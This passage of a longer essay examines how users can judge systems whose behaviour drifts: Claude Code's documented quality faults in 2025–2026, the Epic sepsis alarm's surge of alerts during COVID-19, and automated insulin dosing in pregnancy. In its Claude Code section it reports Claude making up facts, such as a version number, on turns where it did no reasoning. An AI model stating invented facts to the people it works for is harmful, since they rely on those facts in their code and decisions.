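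These are good measures because they are based on what the agent did rather than on anyone's impressions. But the comparison is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. Claude wrote the analysis, and the report's percentages imply that the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, against about 14,900 in the bad one. Between the two periods, the user also went from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more across many projects, which could have changed how Claude worked.

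Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, thanked the author and disputed the main conclusion. The report had linked the decline to an update rolled out in early March that removed Claude's reasoning from the logs. Cherny replied that Claude was still reasoning and that the update only hid it from view. That is a fair objection to any count of visible reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing them.

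The dates don't fit Anthropic's later account very well either. In the logs, reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the effort default changed. Cherny mentioned another change at about the right time. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, with the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February. He then read five transcripts from another user and reported that, although effort was set to high throughout, Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number. On turns with deep reasoning, it had been right. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off as a stopgap. One user found that this helped enormously, but the user who had sent the transcripts kept getting poor results. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so part of the decline may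 have had a cause that the company never publicly confirmed.

Anthropic staff denied the broadest accusations. Cherny answered a claim that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code with "This is false", and a colleague denied on 11 April that it degrades its models to cope with demand. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson pointed out that the changelog had listed the effort change. All of this may well be true, but users who dismiss a dialog announcing a change can miss it much as they would a silent update. One programmer who replied to Cherny didn't know about the new default until the quality of the output collapsed, and lost perhaps a day's work.

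Many users took the denials to mean that the fault was theirs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes several who felt "gaslit". Anthropic rejected the charge of secrecy and said the faults had "specific technical causes that we documented in full". It also acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure at peak hours, which many users suspected was the real reason for the decline. There is no good evidence that Anthropic deliberately lowered quality to save computing power. However, all three changes were meant to save time or tokens, and a company under such pressure will make many changes like these, some of which will accidentally reduce quality.

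### From complaint to diagnosis

| Fault | Active | Days | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | 30 | Investigation prompted by user reports |
| Corrupted output | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | 8 | The same investigation |
| Compiler fault | 26 August – 12 September 2025 | 17 | Errors in Haiku 3.5, then user reports about Opus 3 |
| Lower effort default | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | 34 | User feedback |
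| Deleted reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | 15 | User reports |
| Length limit | 16 – 20 April 2026 | 4 | Broader tests during the investigation |

In 2025 the first complaints came in early August, Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, and most of the fixes were in place by 4 September. In 2026 it began looking into reports almost immediately, in early March, but didn't publish an explanation until 23 April. In both years the early complaints looked like ordinary ones, and overlapping faults with different symptoms made them hard to sort. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, because an explanation several weeks later comes too late to help them. If Anthropic had said only that it was investigating, people would have known to check their work more closely.

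Users' reports covered conditions that internal tests left out, such as sessions resumed the next morning. They also gave engineers actual conversations to examine, which the tests had not. In its April account, Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults.

Claude's six faults in under nine months also far exceed the one detectable change a year that outside monitoring found at a typical host of open-weight models. Counting from the first fault to the last exaggerates the rate, and probably no single user encountered all six. Still, someone who relies on a coding agent should probably assume several harmful changes a year when deciding how often to check it.

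### How much a complaint proves

Complaints of decline follow nearly every release, so these episodes don't show that users are always right. In July 2026, *I used to love Claude* (Grush, 2026) described Claude as increasingly prone to misread harmless requests as sinister. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) notes that people began complaining about Opus 5 within a week of its release that month, saying that it buried answers in explanation and rewrote large sections of code to fix small bugs. These complaints may reflect real faults, a new model's habits, or a few people's unusually bad experiences, and nobody outside the company can easily tell which.

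Claude's quality had declined, but the most widely shared proof of the decline was wrong. On 12 April 2026 the operator of BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up, posted that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 percent to 68.3 percent and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. VentureBeat reports that the software researcher Paul Calcraft soon noticed that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the model had gone from 87.6 percent to 85.4 percent, well within ordinary noise. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active on 12 April, which fell in the six days between the repair of the reasoning bug and the introduction of the length limit.

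A surge of complaints proves little by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has a serious fault in one month out of ten, and that complaints surge in 90 percent of the faulty months and 40 percent of the healthy ones. After a surge, the chance of a fault rises only from 10 percent to 20 percent. Suppose instead that someone posts a specific failure that other people can reproduce, and that this happens in half of the faulty months and 5 percent of the healthy ones. After such a post, the chance of a fault is about 53 percent. A surge of complaints therefore justifies an hour of testing, but not a change of supplier.

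### Daily benchmarks and the promised remedies

The 2025 postmortem led outsiders to set up an ongoing check. MarginLab, which has no tie to any model maker, runs Claude Code daily on a fixed set of programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark, according to qwesr123's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It uses the latest public release of Claude Code, so it tests the harness as well as the model.

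The tracker runs only 50 tasks a day, so its daily scores are very noisy. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a week of results can show a change as small as 4.8 points, and a month of results can show one as small as 2.3. If the 3 percent drop from the length limit meant three points, the tracker would have needed several weeks to detect it, but the fault lasted four days. The limit also arrived on the same day as a better model, whose gains would have masked the loss. An automated benchmark presumably never leaves a session idle for an hour, so the tracker would have missed the deleted-reasoning bug however many tasks it ran.

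Daily benchmarks are better suited to detecting slow or lasting declines. In January 2026, one for Claude Code showed a significant drop of about 4 percent over a month, as qwesr123 pointed out on Hacker News in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*. An Anthropic engineer replied there that the company had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it two days later. A two-day fault is unlikely to account for a month's decline, so either something else was wrong or much of the drop was chance.

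After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised:

- evaluations better able to tell a working system from a broken one, which it would run continuously on its production systems
- faster tools for investigating user reports without giving up privacy
- a check for stray characters before each deployment

These measures seem to have helped with the kind of fault that prompted them. In spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its serving systems were sound. But the new faults were in the harness, and at first neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced them.

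In April 2026 it made a longer list of promises:

- more staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code
- every change to its system prompt would go through a broad set of tests on each model, with engineers checking the effect of each line
- changes that might cost intelligence would get longer trial periods and gradual releases
- engineers would get a better code-review tool, after Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug in a retrospective test that Opus 4.6 failed
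- a new account on X would explain product decisions

There is little later evidence on these faults. In May, InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reported that a Reddit user had still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed its word limits. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which aren't those limits, so the removal may have been real but narrower than people assumed. Other users complained that Claude Code was sending some tasks to the smaller Haiku model, which they could see only in detailed logs. Someone working interactively can correct a weak answer, but in an automated pipeline the damage may not show until several steps later.

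The best numbers come from Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. Claude Code completed about 54 percent of the benchmark's tasks with Opus 4.6 and about 65 percent with Opus 4.7. It stayed at that level for a month, then fell over about a week to 52 percent on the latest day. Brown didn't know the cause. He sells a service for switching between models, which gives him an interest in showing that they drift. A 13-point fall on one day is also just within the margin of error for 50 tasks. A full week below the old level would be much stronger evidence, but Brown gives a figure only for the last day. Even after the fall, Claude Code scored about as well as it had with Opus 4.6, so only someone who had come to expect the higher scores would have had reason to complain.

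## A sepsis alarm in hospitals before and during COVID-19

In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed the patients in hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model, but the software stayed the same, unlike the software Claude's users relied on in 2025 and 2026. The model is an alarm for sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that stops organs working properly and is a leading cause of death in hospital.

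Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital alerted staff at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

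Hospitals had good reasons to want such an alarm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4 percent increase in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment, and doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. Guidelines strongly recommend screening, and federal agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. But hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A hospital that didn't run its own test had only Epic's figures to judge the model by.

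### Michigan's test of the alarm

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They looked at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The alarm went off in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent.

The alarm flagged 843 of the patients with sepsis and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 percent. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12 percent. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they had responded only to each patient's first alert.

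Both figures depend on the alert threshold, unlike discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

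In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the difference in results to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but Epic had measured how well the model recognised sepsis that clinicians were already treating, whereas hospitals wanted the model to find cases that clinicians would miss. The model caught only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

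Later work was even less favourable. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had any tests or treatment. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by prescribing them.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of this version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Even before the pandemic, then, a good result at one hospital was weak evidence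 that the model would do well at another.

### The spring of 2020

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
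|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients, but this explains only part of the change. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14 percent and left the number of alerts at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from the model's errors on patients with COVID-19, or from both.

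At the University of Michigan, nurses reported that the number of alerts had become untenable. The hospital's committee on clinical AI, which Singh chaired, decided to pause the alarm in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, calls the alerts spurious and says that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Presumably a fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection now often meant COVID-19.

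This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the alert counts because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts were probably right. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2 percent of infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. In the first months, a third of the patients with this sepsis died.

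The pause was still reasonable. Many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment. Nurses also had little time to spare. The validation study showed the following year that the hospital had lost very little by pausing the alerts.

Nurses are well placed to notice too many alerts but not too few, because nothing appears on the screen when the model misses a case. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases only by going back through the records. If the pandemic had led to fewer alerts instead of more, staff might not have complained.

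Finlayson and colleagues give a checklist of changes that should prompt a hospital to recheck its models. Some are changes in technology. One model for detecting hip fractures depended on which scanner took the image, and a routine update to a records system can alter the definition of a variable that a model uses. Others are changes in the patients, as when a city hospital takes over rural practices. Behaviour can change too, for example when a celebrity's diagnosis brings in people with few or no symptoms. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report such changes, and ask a committee to act on them and tell the clinicians that it has noted their concerns.

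Finlayson and colleagues describe the Michigan model as decommissioned, but the hospital had resumed the model's alerts by the time it installed a new version in November 2024.

### How quickly medical models drift

Most drift in medicine is slower than this, and it often affects calibration while discrimination still looks fine. When a model is well calibrated, about 20 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 20 percent risk have the predicted event.

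Suppose a model predicts a 20 percent risk of kidney injury for 200 patients and a 5 percent risk for another 800. If it is well calibrated, about 40 patients in each group will have an injury, or 80 in all. Then better care cuts everyone's risk by a quarter. Now 60 patients have an injury, 30 in each group, and the model's prediction of 80 is a third too high. The first group still has four times the risk of the second, so the AUROC stays at about 0.66. But a hospital that gives a costly treatment to everyone with a predicted risk above 18 percent will treat 200 patients whose real risk is 15 percent.

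In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) followed this kind of drift for nine years. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients from each later year up to 2012. All seven remained able to distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75 according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, but they came to overpredict the risk of kidney injury as its rate fell from 7.7 to 6.2 percent.

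The regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, overpredicted more and more over the years. The machine-learning models' overprediction stayed small and stable, and the random forest and neural network stayed calibrated across more of the range of risk. Epic's first sepsis model was also a regression, but that alone doesn't show that it drifted quickly. It was a penalised regression, which keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that one penalised regression for predicting deaths drifted about as little as a random forest.

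Overprediction can become severe. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes the record of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average risk of 5.6 percent, and 4.1 percent of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6 percent, but only 2.8 percent died.

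Hospitals can often correct such errors without building a new model. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks without changing the rest of the model. In the kidney example, multiplying every risk by 0.75 would be enough. Retraining re-estimates the model's weights using data from newer patients, which takes more data and work. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a later study in which Davis and colleagues monitored a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure for six years and updated it only when monitoring showed a need. After one retraining and two recalibrations, the updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk. In 2017, Davis and colleagues had advised hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift and not to rely only on updates every year or two.

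Sepsis prediction also seems to drift slowly in ordinary times. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model built on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from its own period. In the 24 hospitals, by contrast, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in a few weeks. A yearly check would be adequate for slow drift but would probably come far too late for fast drift.

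The cause may also be a change in how the hospital works. *Validation is not enough* found that missing inputs, delayed data and similar changes in workflow were more strongly associated with loss of calibration than changes in the patients. A hospital can also start using a model on different people. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021, that number rose to about 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group. For the original kind of patient, the number was still about 22.

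### When staff act on the warnings

Vanderbilt also tracked a model that predicts readmissions. In the last year of monitoring, the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions may have begun to fall. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the model had started to overpredict or the hospital had become better at keeping people well after they went home.

A model in use is generally hard to monitor when people act on its warnings, because preventing the predicted harm makes the model look less accurate. Suppose that 100 patients in 1,000 will have a kidney injury if nobody intervenes. An alarm flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, so its positive predictive value is 40 percent and its sensitivity is 80 percent. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 injuries. The records then show 40 injuries among the flagged patients and 20 among the rest. The alarm's positive predictive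 value appears to be 20 percent and its sensitivity 67 percent, although the alarm is as good as before. If the treatment had worked every time, both figures would be zero.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When the alarm raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40 percent too low and its positive predictive value about 65 percent too low. A hospital that relied on those figures might abandon an effective alarm because the treatment it prompted had lowered its measured performance.

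The problem doesn't affect the share of unflagged patients who stay well, provided the alarm influences staff only through its alerts. In the example, 780 of the 800 unflagged patients stay well however staff treat the flagged ones. A rise in injuries among unflagged patients is therefore a more trustworthy sign of trouble than a rise in apparent false alarms.

Acting on alerts can also make a sepsis alarm look better than it is. Researchers often count a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the diagnosis that later confirms it. A model can also stay accurate because it does harm. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model predicts will die, more of those patients will die, as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies when this happens and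 finds that a fall in discrimination after a model goes into use may be a sign of benefit.

Retraining on the hospital's latest records can make a model worse, because it learns to treat patients whom staff rescued as if they had never been in danger. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that after a single retraining, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. It also reports that when a hospital used a kidney-injury model and a mortality model together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

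### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to hide the model's output for a random sample of patients and measure its accuracy on them, in effect running a permanent randomised trial. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult, because once an alarm is part of normal care, the patients in the sample may be worse off without it. The objection is weaker for an alarm that has never been shown to help patients, as was arguably true of Epic's first version.

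It is easier to check only untreated patients, whose outcomes the alarm can't have changed. But these patients are not a random sample, and *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that checking only them can raise the rate of false alarms about the model. A hospital could instead watch whether patients do better overall, but outcomes also depend on the season, other changes in care, whether staff trust the alarm and whether the treatment works.

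Some researchers have proposed adding treatment to the model as another input. This works only if treated and untreated patients are comparable given the model's other inputs, which is seldom true. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may assign a higher risk to patients because they were treated, which moves its predictions even further from actual outcomes.

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alarm prevented and adding them to the recorded ones. In the kidney example, the alarm raised the share of patients treated from zero to 20 percent, and treatment lowered the treated patients' risk of injury by 20 percentage points. The alarm therefore prevented injuries in 4 percent of the 1,000 patients, or 40 people. Adding these to the 40 recorded injuries among the 200 flagged patients gives 80, a true positive predictive value of 40 percent.

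The method recovered the true figures in simulations, but it needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. Nobody can test whether unmeasured differences between patients have distorted that estimate. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, while the Epic model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so it would need further work before a hospital could use it with that model.

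Probably few hospitals have tried anything this elaborate. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) searched for published methods of monitoring medical AI and found 39 suitable sources. Only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Many of the methods track a model's inputs so that hospitals don't have to wait for outcomes, but changes in inputs are a poor indicator of changes in performance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

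Small hospitals also see too few cases to tell drift from chance. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* suggests they could pool their data through regional exchanges. It also notes that a commercial model's licence may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain the model. A hospital that finds a fault can then only change the threshold, switch the model off or wait for the maker to fix it. Singh has called for more regulatory oversight and open models that outsiders can test easily.

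### The second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees and was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Each hospital can also tune it on data from its own past patients, which the first version's fixed weights did not allow.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025, in four health systems that had tuned it locally. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the tests supported the developer's figures. The new version was also much better than the old one at identifying patients with sepsis before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

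Even after local tuning, the results varied from place to place:

| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

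If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. The last column shows a limitation that the AUROC does not reflect. In the first hour, the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

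The figures in the table also make the model look better because they count it as right if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold, whereas staff have to deal with alerts as they arrive. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, they found that staff would have had to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total substantially but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

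The new version was sending alerts while the old one ran silently, so any cultures and antibiotics that the alerts prompted would have favoured the new version in the comparison. Any test on a model in use has this weakness. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarm for patient care. The researchers found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the switch, which suggests that this bias was small. The study was not designed to show whether the alarm saves lives.

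By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan team published its results.

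## Automated insulin dosing when the user becomes pregnant

In spring 2020 the hospitals' patients changed while their sepsis alarm stayed the same. The same can happen with one person's device. If a woman with type 1 diabetes becomes pregnant after years of using an automated system to dose her insulin, she needs something different from the system, even though it works exactly as it did before.

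People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject or pump it. *Rollout of Closed-Loop Technology to Pregnant Women with Type 1 Diabetes* describes the three parts of an automated system, also called a closed-loop system. A sensor measures glucose continuously, a pump delivers insulin, and an algorithm adjusts the pump according to the sensor's readings. Many systems are hybrids, in which the user still has to ask for insulin at meals. CamAPS FX, a phone app from Cambridge, uses a method called model predictive control, which works roughly as follows:

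1. Take the latest glucose reading and the record of recent insulin and meals.
2. Use equations for how insulin and food affect glucose to predict the next few hours under different doses.
3. Choose the dose that should keep glucose closest to a target.
4. Deliver it, and start again at the next reading.

Many dosing algorithms, including this one, are control programs that engineers write, similar to autopilot software. They are not learned models like the ones behind chatbots, but the same question of reliance applies, because the user can't recompute every dose and has to judge the system by how well it has done so far.

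These systems have done well outside pregnancy. *Closed-loop systems* lists trials in which CamAPS FX increased the time older adults spent in the usual glucose range by 8.6 percentage points, and a rival system, Control-IQ, increased it for young children by 12.4 points. *Technology advances in diabetes pregnancy* reports no evidence that any hybrid system is better than another outside pregnancy.

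### What pregnancy changes

The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, but in pregnancy it is 63 to 140. *Use of Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System during Pregnancy* gives the consensus goal as more than 70 percent of the time in the pregnancy range and less than 4 percent below it. Women are often more sensitive to insulin early in pregnancy and then become resistant to it, so in the second and third trimesters they typically need two to three times as much, and the amount varies widely from day to day.

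Poor glucose control is also more dangerous during pregnancy. About half of babies born to women with type 1 diabetes have complications, such as preterm birth or a large birth weight, and high glucose in the mother is the main risk factor. But aiming for lower glucose can cause severe hypoglycaemia (very low glucose), which is a leading cause of serious illness and death in these mothers.

An algorithm that responds to glucose readings can follow rising insulin needs to some extent, but it can't detect that pregnancy calls for a lower glucose target. The same readings can look good or bad depending on the target range. In one trial, women who were about to start automated dosing had glucose between 63 and 180 mg/dL for 71 percent of the time, but between 63 and 140 mg/dL for only 48 percent. A good record from before pregnancy shows that a system can meet the wider range, but the user now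 needs to know whether it can meet the narrower one.

For years, doctors had to rely on records of how automated insulin dosing performed in people who weren't pregnant. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, describes the case for using these systems in pregnancy as "largely extrapolated" from such performance.

### Three trials

Three randomised trials, each using a different system, have since tested the extrapolation. All compared automated dosing with usual care (injections or an ordinary pump) and measured glucose continuously.

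*AiDAPT*, published in 2023, recruited 124 pregnant women at nine British clinics to test CamAPS FX. After adjustment for differences between the groups, women who used the app spent 10.5 percentage points more of their time in the pregnancy glucose range than the control group, or about two and a half hours more a day. Severe hypoglycaemia was about equally common, with six events among app users and five in the control group.

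*Comparing advanced hybrid closed loop therapy and standard insulin therapy* (Benhalima, Beunen and colleagues, 2024) reports on CRISTAL, a trial of Medtronic's MiniMed 780G. The trial's protocol, *Closed-loop insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (CRISTAL)*, lists 12 hospitals in Belgium and the Netherlands as the setting. Overall time in the pregnancy glucose range did not differ significantly between women using the 780G and those on standard insulin therapy. But medwireNews reports that 780G users spent about 24 more minutes a night in range and 19 fewer minutes a day below it, and were more satisfied with their treatment.

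The CIRCUIT trial tested Tandem's Control-IQ at 14 centres in Canada and Australia. According to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2025), Control-IQ users spent three more hours a day in the target glucose range than the other group, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. They had one episode of severe hypoglycaemia and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The other group had one episode of ketoacidosis.

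| | AiDAPT | CRISTAL | CIRCUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | CamAPS FX | MiniMed 780G | Control-IQ |
| Women randomised | 124 | 95 | 91 |
| Average HbA1c at the start | 7.7% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Time in pregnancy range, automated | 68.2% | 66.5% | 65.4% |
| Time in pregnancy range, usual care | 55.6% | 63.2% | 50.3% |
| Adjusted difference | 10.5 points | not significant | 12.5 points |

(HbA1c reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, and lower is better.)

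Medtronic announced its result under the title *CRISTAL study published in The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology shows promising outcomes* (2024). In a published comment, Helen Murphy and Eleanor Scott called the same result "disappointing". They attributed the difference from AiDAPT mainly to the systems rather than the women, because the women in CRISTAL benefited similarly whatever their starting HbA1c. Murphy had led AiDAPT and Scott had worked on it. Healio (2024) reports that Murphy recommended "hybrid closed-loop, but not just any hybrid closed-loop" at a conference that spring.

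The table gives some reason to doubt Murphy and Scott's view. The three automated groups ended up within 3 points of each other, while the usual-care groups were 13 points apart. The women in CRISTAL already had tight control and nearly all used pumps, so the 780G had less room to improve on their existing treatment. On the other hand, the women in AiDAPT reached the same level from a worse start, which fits Murphy and Scott's view. None of the three trials compared two systems directly, so the question remains open.

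*Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* (Chillakanti, Young and colleagues, 2024) suggests a mechanism. Users can't set the 780G's target below 100, whereas the AiDAPT team recommended 81 to 90 from about the fifth month. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Control-IQ had no pregnancy target either and did well in CIRCUIT.

Usual care is the right comparison for a woman deciding whether to rely on a system. Raz's test also depends on whether she would do better by following the adviser than by her own efforts. Someone who already keeps her glucose in range 63 percent of the time has less to gain from automation than someone at 50 percent. The trials provide less evidence on whether a woman who already uses one system should keep it or switch to another. Only three of the 124 women in AiDAPT were on automated dosing when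 they joined.

### Approval, off-label use and restored trust

CamAPS FX has been approved in Europe for use in pregnancy since March 2020, based on two small studies. Its makers then added personal glucose targets that the user can adjust, so AiDAPT was partly a test of a new version. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared the app in May 2024, including for use in pregnancy if the linked glucose sensor is suitable. But Americans still couldn't use it two years later because no compatible pump had US clearance.

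Medtronic (2025) announced European approval of the 780G for pregnancy in July 2025, fifteen months after the CRISTAL trial. Murphy and Scott had wanted Medtronic to refine the algorithm before anyone recommended it for pregnant women. The approval is compatible with the trial's results, since a system can be safe and useful in pregnancy without outperforming good usual care.

Many women used systems off label, meaning for a purpose outside their approval. Stathi, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced Hybrid Closed Loop Systems in Pregnancy*, reviewed 42 pregnant women at two London hospitals, 18 of whom had been on a closed-loop system beforehand. They note that doctors use all the commercial algorithms in pregnancy, although Europe has licensed only two for it. Chillakanti and colleagues mention that users can work around algorithms whose glucose targets are too high by entering more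 carbohydrate than they have eaten, so that the pump gives more insulin. This may well work, but the algorithm then bases its predictions on a false record of meals.

Control-IQ is an example of how re-validation can restore trust as well as remove it. It was already on sale but not approved for pregnancy when the American Diabetes Association's *Smart Insulin Tech Helps Pregnant Women with Type 1 Diabetes* (2025) announced the CIRCUIT results. On 27 April 2026, Tandem Diabetes Care (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared Control-IQ+ for pregnancy because of that trial. A woman who had earlier gone back to injections because nobody had tested Control-IQ in pregnancy would have had good reason to be cautious, but on average she would have given up three hours a day with her glucose in the target range. The trial tested Control-IQ, whereas the clearance is for its successor, Control-IQ+,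 so some of the evidence still has to carry over between versions.

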